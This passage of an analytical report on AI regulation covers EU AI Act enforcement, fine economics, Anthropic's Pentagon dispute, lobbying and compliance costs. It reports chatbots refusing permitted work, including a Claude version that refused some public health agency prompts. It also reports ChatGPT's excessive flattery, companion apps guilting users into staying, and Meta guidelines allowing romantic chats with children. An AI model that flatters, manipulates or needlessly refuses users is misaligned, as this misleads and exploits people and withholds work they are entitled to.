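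Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and nobody used them here to help a job applicant or the victim of a deepfake, so their use does not show that the United States is better at protecting rights. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the usual requirements for public consultation and court review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. An October analysis in Lawfare described the arrangement that has developed since June as a licensing system in all but name.

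The AI Act deliberately slows the Commission down. A company's rights to a hearing and to court review also protect the public from a regulator that favours one developer or punishes a developer for its chatbot's political statements. A government that can remove a model within days, without having to explain fully why, could use the same power against a model that answers questions about that government's abuses.

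Regulators can act fast without giving up legal safeguards. In 2023, Italy issued an urgent order against ChatGPT within ten days of the data leak that prompted it, under a law that lets companies appeal. The order led OpenAI to change the product, although a court later overturned the fine that followed. Malaysia's temporary block on Grok similarly targeted a specific harm, and it ended once the company had promised safeguards. When a harm spreads within hours, such an order is probably more useful than a large fine two years later.

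### Is it too early to judge?

The AI Office mostly does use its powers. The Commission opened its first case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. By that standard, it is normal for the AI Office to have issued no fines after four months, and a rushed decision that a court overturned would damage the AI Act more than a slow one. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative, so formal requests are already a change in tone for the companies that receive them.

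The same patience makes less sense elsewhere. New York had more than two years before the state auditors arrived, and they found that the city was hardly looking for violations. The EU countries without a contact point missed a 2025 deadline, and the complexity of a new technology did not prevent them from choosing an office and notifying Brussels.

The new ban on sexual deepfake tools should show sooner than the hacking cases whether regulators will use their powers to protect rights, because the AI Office can enforce it without settling what systemic risk means or waiting for a technical standard. Its staff could start by testing whether Grok will make a sexual deepfake from a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to the test.

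## What happens when protecting rights costs money?

A regulator that uses its powers can still fail to deter a company. By Becker's formula, a penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from the violation. The largest AI developers now earn so much that even a fine in the billions may not be enough.

### Eleven days of sales

The AI Act's maximum fine for model providers, 3% of yearly turnover, equals about eleven days of sales. For example, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At that rate, its yearly revenue would be $68 billion and the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

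Suppose a proper risk assessment would delay a new model by a month, and the model will raise sales by 20%. A company of this size would gain about $1.1 billion in revenue by skipping the assessment. The delay and the sales increase are both assumptions, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has skipped such an assessment.

| Chance of receiving the maximum fine | Expected fine | Does skipping the assessment pay? |
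|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.2 billion | Yes |
| 25% | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| 50% | $1.0 billion | Yes, slightly |
| 75% | $1.5 billion | No |

The company breaks even at a 56% chance of the maximum fine. If the model raised sales by more than 36%, the extra revenue would exceed the fine even if the fine were certain. But revenue overstates the gain, because running a model is expensive. Anthropic returned to an operating loss that quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If half the extra revenue went on computing, the break-even chance would fall to 28%.

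For a company growing this fast, the maximum fine can be much lower in practice, because the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times the figure a year earlier. If its revenue for all of 2025 was around $5 billion, as estimated, the Commission could fine it at most $150 million in 2026, less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter of that year. A fine in 2027 could be many times larger, so the Commission might have a stronger threat if it acts later.

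Suppose a regulator also orders the company to withdraw the model for three months, Europe accounts for a fifth of the company's sales, and half of those sales depend on the model. The company would lose a further $1.7 billion, and the break-even chance would drop from 56% to 30%. Customers who switched to a rival might not come back. But a withdrawal also hurts hospitals and businesses that have built the model into their work, which gives the regulator good reason to hesitate.

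Companies sometimes compare expected penalties with revenue in writing. In November 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents in which staff expected regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion over fraudulent ads, while the riskiest of these ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Meta said the documents gave a selective picture of its work against fraud. Meta later agreed to pay a much larger penalty of $18 billion over children's safety, equal to about a month of its 2025 sales.

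### Why a careful company can lose to a careless one

Suppose two providers are about to release similar models, and each can either spend a month testing for discrimination or skip the tests. The table shows their profits in millions of dollars, using invented figures.

| | Company B tests | Company B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 60, B earns 130 |
| Company A skips | A earns 130, B earns 60 | A earns 90, B earns 90 |

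Companies A and B each earn 30 more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. So both skip, and both earn less than if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A manager at either company could want to test and still fear being the only one to do so.

A law with an expected penalty of 50 for skipping testing would make testing the better choice for each company, whatever the other does, and both would end up with 100. But the law has to cover both companies. The AI Act doesn't help a careful European company that loses a sale in Brazil to a rival that never sells in Europe.

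Debt and spending plans can make it harder for a company to hold back a model that is ready to sell. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next twelve months. That $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate.

The example also assumes that customers don't care about testing. If a tested model earned an extra 40 because customers trusted it more, both companies would test without any law.

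### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than the public's, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without human control. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the company gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He offered to help the military move to another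 supplier if it disagreed.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, objected to giving a supplier a veto over military decisions. His position has some democratic merit, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But it depends on the law already setting the right limits, which was the point in dispute.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or consider using emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

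| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a second law |
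| 27 August | Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism |
| 25 September | The Washington court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic for its speech. No one in her court disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. She also pointed out that a senior official was still negotiating a contract the day after the formal designation, and wrote that "we are very close here".

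The majority in Washington found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court had earlier contrasted the risk of interfering with military decisions during an active conflict with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

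The two courts' concerns are partly compatible. Anthropic may be unable to turn Claude off, but Claude can still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version refused some prompts from the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon can check a model for such refusals before relying on it, and buy a different one if it finds too many. That makes it harder to justify barring contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

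After the first, temporary rulings, Anthropic could not take new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The later rulings appear to leave it in much the same position. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The request was still undecided on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case.

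The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Spread over two years, it comes to about half a day's sales each year at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the measures.

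Other developers took the work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A few days later, after public criticism, it strengthened the wording on surveillance. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose".

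Anthropic's limits gave human rights only narrow protection. They covered surveillance of Americans, but the company's policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the right to privacy in the Covenant does not depend on citizenship. Anthropic also could not see how the military used Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to honor the limits. A law against mass surveillance with AI would have bound the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

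### Products that earn more when people stay

A chatbot company can earn more from subscriptions or advertising if people come back often, and some people come back because a chatbot flatters them or makes them feel guilty for leaving.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that praised users so excessively that the company withdrew it within days. The New York Times later reported that people in tests had been more likely to return to this version daily, and that OpenAI had released it even though employees who checked its behaviour thought something was wrong. That October, according to the newspaper, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

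Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They analysed 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that in more than a third, the chatbot answered with a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such answers increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

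Companies also have a reason to stop, because participants in the same research who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to leave the app and speak badly of it. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, showed no such tactics, so they are avoidable. The experiments did not include children, who may find it harder to recognise that a chatbot is manipulating them.

For minors, the best evidence comes from companies' own decisions. In August 2025, Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. That November, Character.AI, facing lawsuits over harm to minors, ended open-ended chats for under-18s. The company had said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users. The same decision would have been much harder for a company with mostly teenage users.

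### How the EU delayed its own rules

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and the law firm Cooley reports that this had raised serious concerns among companies and member states. A firm selling a CV-sorting tool might have paid for one method of testing for bias, then learned a year later that the official standard required another.

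The other argument was cost. The Commission included the AI proposal in a wider package of digital legislation and expected the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. White & Case explains that legislators separated the AI part and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before the August deadline. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline.

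Rights groups objected that the EU was weakening protections before anyone had tried them. In November 2025, 127 organisations called the planned changes to EU digital law "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Their criticism covered the whole package, including proposed changes to privacy law that legislators are still negotiating.

The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register AI systems that they consider harmless but that operate in a high-risk area such as hiring. The EU's data protection bodies opposed this, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, and legislators kept a simpler form of registration. Without registration, a provider could have wrongly exempted its CV tool without leaving any public record.

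| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Start once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Start on fixed dates in those two months, ready or not |
| Systems that providers exempt themselves | No registration | Simplified registration |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Governments encourage it, with no duty on companies | Companies keep a weaker duty to support it |
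| Sensitive data used to find bias | Broader permission | Broader permission, but only where strictly necessary |
| Marking of synthetic content by older systems | Delayed to February 2027 | Delayed to December 2026 |
| Sexual deepfake tools | No ban | Banned |

Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules and into separate product legislation. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an AI feature that only helps users or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. They also gave countries another year to set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme where companies can test AI systems.

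Paul Weiss calls the result "a modest delay", which is a fair description for companies. But people affected by hiring tools must wait another 16 months for the high-risk rules. In that time, an agency that filters 10,000 job applicants a year would filter about 13,000.

The delay also rewarded companies for putting off compliance. A software firm that had waited could keep its money for another 16 months, after a competitor had already spent money preparing for August 2026. Fixed dates should make waiting less attractive this time, if companies believe legislators won't move the dates again.

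Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company may not rely on a general clause against certain uses as a cheaper way to avoid high-risk duties if its marketing or technical examples make those uses foreseeable. It must exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials. A provider that advertises its chatbot to recruiters could therefore not avoid the duties just by banning hiring decisions in its terms of use.

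### Lobbying and political money

In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act. They got a shorter delay, mainly to the high-risk rules. The missing standards would have been a problem even without the letter, so it is unclear how much difference the letter made.

Technology companies can afford to lobby constantly. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, calculated in October 2025 that the industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. The figures come from companies' own entries in the EU's lobbying register and cover all digital policy, not only AI. Some of this lobbying is useful because legislators need to know whether a test is technically possible. But job applicants don't have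 a comparable budget to tell legislators what happens when nobody runs the test.

OpenAI's lobbying shows that a company can support regulation in general without accepting a particular duty. According to a document obtained by TIME, OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. The argument was reasonable, because the risks do depend on use, but it was also an argument for putting most of the duties on OpenAI's customers.

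In the United States, companies and their executives also fund election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group named Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as the first candidate it would oppose. Meta has funded political groups of its own.

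Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. These sums predate most of the 2026 campaign and don't show what any donor got in return. They suggest that the industry disagrees about regulation, although the side that wants fewer state rules started with far more money.

In a case closer to children's rights, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in October 2025 that requires safeguards on companion chatbots and allows injured users to sue. But he vetoed a stricter bill, which would have prohibited making these chatbots available to minors if they were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Technology groups had lobbied against that bill. Newsom said it could have led to a complete ban on minors using these products, an objection he could have held without any lobbying.

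### What compliance costs

Estimates of what regulation costs differ greatly. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its value. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using the system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

A company without a quality management system, the written procedures and records it uses to control its work, would pay much more. Researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) estimated for the Commission that a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A software firm with 1,000 customers could cover the higher set-up cost with €330 from each, but a firm with ten customers would need €33,000 from each, which might exceed the price of its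 tool.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, used the CEPS researchers' work to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could lose 40% of its profit by deploying a high-risk system. The researchers replied that this misread their figures, because many firms already had some of the required procedures and only a minority of AI systems would be high-risk. Their objection to the total is convincing, but a small firm with none of these procedures could still face a large bill.

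All these figures are forecasts, but researchers have measured the effects of an earlier law, the EU's privacy law (GDPR). *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave Google's store and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have survived only by misusing people's data, but others were probably useful. The researchers estimated that consumers lost out overall, although their measure did not include the value of better privacy.

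The cost of protecting rights can affect rights as well as profits. If an expensive audit drives a small AI provider out of business, employers have fewer tools to choose from and may end up using a biased one from a dominant provider.

### When protecting rights pays

Companies can also earn money by being careful. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose 295% in a day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement. Refusing the Pentagon clearly did not ruin Anthropic, whose revenue grew quickly for the rest of the year, although most of that growth probably came from what Claude could do, and Lin's injunction had protected the company from much of the damage.

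Companies' concern for their reputations has affected surveillance products before. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general facial recognition software, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. But IBM had little business to lose in this market, and specialist companies such as Clearview AI continued to supply the police.

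Business customers have more bargaining power than the public. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to cover many of their business customers' legal costs if someone sues over copyright in AI output. Customers wanted that protection, and competition helped them get it. An employer might similarly demand proof that a hiring tool does not discriminate, particularly after the Workday case showed that rejected applicants can sue. But the employer would want that proof to protect itself, and may lose interest where applicants are unlikely to find out what happened.

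Insurers reward care in much the same way. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from ordinary liability policies. A company that wants cover may need a specialist insurer, and at least one, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties its insurance to an audit. A lower premium gives a company a reason to fix a problem before anyone is hurt. But insurers price the claims they expect to pay, so they have little reason to care about violations that nobody can sue over.

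Investors and employees can push companies too. In 2024, shareholder proposals for reports on the use of AI won about 43% of the vote at Netflix and 37.5% at Apple. Neither passed, but both results were high for proposals that management opposed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that several investors supported Anthropic in the Washington court, as did technology trade groups and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Their support did not change the majority's decision.

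Governments may be the most influential customers. Public bodies in the EU spend about 14% of the region's economic output on goods and services. In the United States, the White House told civilian agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it, and to stop using systems that did not meet minimum standards. Ten months later, the same administration punished a supplier for insisting on limits, so governments can use their buying power to weaken safeguards as well as to strengthen them.
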